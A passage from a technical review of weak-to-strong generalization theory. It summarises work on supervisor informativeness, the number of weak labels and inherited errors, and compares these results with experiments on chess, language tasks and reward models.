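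The original result does not cover classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to cross-entropy, again for convex sets. For non-convex sets, they obtain a similar guarantee for a weighted mixture of several strong models, whereas the usual experiment trains only one student. The guarantee includes an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

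### An informative supervisor and a floor on the error

More recent theory also models the student's pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a student whose output is a nonlinear function of a single weighted sum of the inputs in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student must find the right direction for its weights to learn the task. They model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most.

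If pretraining places the student close enough to the true direction, training on weak labels keeps it nearby. After T steps, its expected squared distance from the truth is at most about

k^T × D_start + (1 − k^T) × D_floor

where k is slightly below 1. D_start is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the guarantee holds. D_floor depends on the learning rate and on the square of the supervisor's bias, which measures how far the weak labels distort the direction of training. The bound therefore improves early on and then levels off. A student that starts from random weights stays near chance in this model, even with true labels.

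Besides good pretraining and a small learning rate, the theorem requires an informative supervisor. The supervisor's direction must have a fixed minimum correlation with the true one, however many dimensions the problem has. Its bias must also stay below a limit, at which the bias alone would put the floor at half of D_start. A supervisor like Wu and Sahai's, whose correlation with the truth shrinks towards zero, fails the correlation requirement. The theorem is still consistent with their result, because its conditions are sufficient for learning and may not be necessary.

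Under the theorem, training on weak labels could also make a student worse, because a student that starts closer to the truth than the floor could move away from the truth. This fits the chess students that ended below their zero-shot accuracy, but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it cannot show that such a loss will occur.

To test the role of pretraining, Yao and colleagues used as students 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. One-billion-parameter models from the same families supervised them by labelling preference pairs. The earliest Pythia students did no better than their supervisor, later ones surpassed it, and the gain then levelled off with some fluctuation. On the harmlessness data, how well a linear probe could do the task from a Pythia checkpoint's internal representations explained about 90% of the variation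 in the student's results.

These results support the view that reward models gain little when the student's representations don't fit the task. The rise and fall of accuracy in OpenAI's reward-model training also resembles Yao and colleagues' longer simulations, in which students overtook the supervisor and then drifted slowly back towards it. However, the checkpoint experiment varied the amount of student pretraining and kept the supervisor the same, so it doesn't test how informative a supervisor has to be.

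### Too few and too many weak labels

In Wu and Sahai's successful phase, a near-chance supervisor needs to provide many labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that too many labels can remove the gain. Their supervisor and student are linear regression models with the same features and training rule. The student is trained to fit m of the supervisor's predictions exactly.

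Once the number of labels, m, reaches the number of features, the supervisor's predictions determine all of the student's weights, and the student becomes an exact copy of its supervisor. With fewer labels, it keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. It tends to keep more in directions where the inputs vary a lot, so it outperforms the supervisor if the signal in those directions is stronger than the supervisor's errors. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and error alike and gains nothing.

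The range of m that produces a gain depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance in direction i be i^(−α). When α is between 1 and 2, a gain occurs whenever m is a fixed fraction, below one, of the number of features. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, the fraction must also exceed a threshold. With a very noisy supervisor, gains can occur in two separate ranges of m, one with a handful of labels and another where the number of labels is comparable to the number of features.

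A noisier supervisor is easier to beat. When the noise is low and α is 1.5, doubling the noise variance in the supervisor's training labels cuts the smallest useful m to about a quarter of its value. But in regression, beating a very noisy supervisor shows little, because even a model that always predicts zero might do it.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows a similar pattern when the student is a small neural network that learns its own features. The supervisor recognises an easy pattern but guesses on examples that contain only a hard one. As in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, the student can learn the hard pattern from examples that contain both. If there are too few weak labels, it memorises noise instead. If there are very many, it learns the task early in training, but in simulations it later loses this advantage as it fits the wrong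 labels.

They also tested real images by pairing handwritten digits and asking whether both were odd or both even. Some digits were so dim that they were hard to recognise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
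| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points, so the rise and fall is only suggestive. The theorem also requires examples with both patterns to be much more common than those with only the hard one. A supervisor of this kind that is 52% accurate would be guessing on about 96% of the examples, which is far outside the theorem's conditions. A small model that is 85% accurate because it handles the easy cases well fits those conditions much better.

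OpenAI's reward models fit the prediction that too many labels do harm, since their accuracy could fall during a single pass through the data, when every example was new. The prediction is largely untested for chess and the language tasks, because the main experiments did not vary the number of weak labels while holding the supervisor fixed.

### Errors the student can represent

How much of the supervisor's error the student inherits depends on the kind of error as well as the number of labels. Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

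For a student that finds the best fit within a fixed set of linear functions, the rule is

student error = ceiling error + inherited error

The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and training filters out the rest. The numbers in the example result if, for instance, the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1 and the ceiling error is 2. If the student filters out the part of size 4, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the part of size 1, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's 5. When the ceiling error is zero, the gain equals the filtered error, which is the misfit result of Charikar and colleagues.

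A tiny supervisor should therefore be most useful when its mistakes depend on things the student can't represent, and least useful when the student can reproduce all of them. OpenAI's SciQ probe experiment closely fits this prediction. The student could represent every error its supervisors made, and it barely outperformed them.

The rule is harder to apply to the other findings. A large language model can probably represent almost any mistake a small one makes, so on a strict reading of the rule it should inherit nearly all of them. Yet students on the language tasks clearly outperformed their supervisors. On these tasks, what a student learns first in a short training run seems to matter more than what it could represent.

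### How far the models are from full finetuning

Most of these results assume that the student's features stay fixed. Wu and Sahai argue that full finetuning behaves similarly if the weights barely change, because a linear model then approximates the changes in output. Linear probes and classifiers trained on a frozen model match the assumption more closely. But theory that assumes fixed features leaves out the damage to representations that Le and colleagues found in reward models.

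Oh and colleagues let the student's features change, but their network has only two layers and learns from artificial data with cleanly separated patterns. Yao and colleagues' nonlinear student has to learn only one direction. Neither analysis covers a student that writes chess moves or solutions, where a wrong answer can take many forms.

The student in the linear models also starts from a different point than GPT-4 did. Before training, some of its features are more prominent than others, but it has no ability on the task. GPT-4 already had some ability on both the chess and the language tasks, so weak labels could also make it worse. Among these theories, only the 2026 work on pretraining assumes a student with some knowledge of the task, and it requires a supervisor that stays informative.

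An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by keeping a supervisor at around 52% accuracy and increasing the number of weak labels. In Wu and Sahai's successful phase, the student's accuracy would rise from chance to well above its supervisor's. If the student were imitating the supervisor, the two would agree more and more on new examples while the student's accuracy stayed near 52%.
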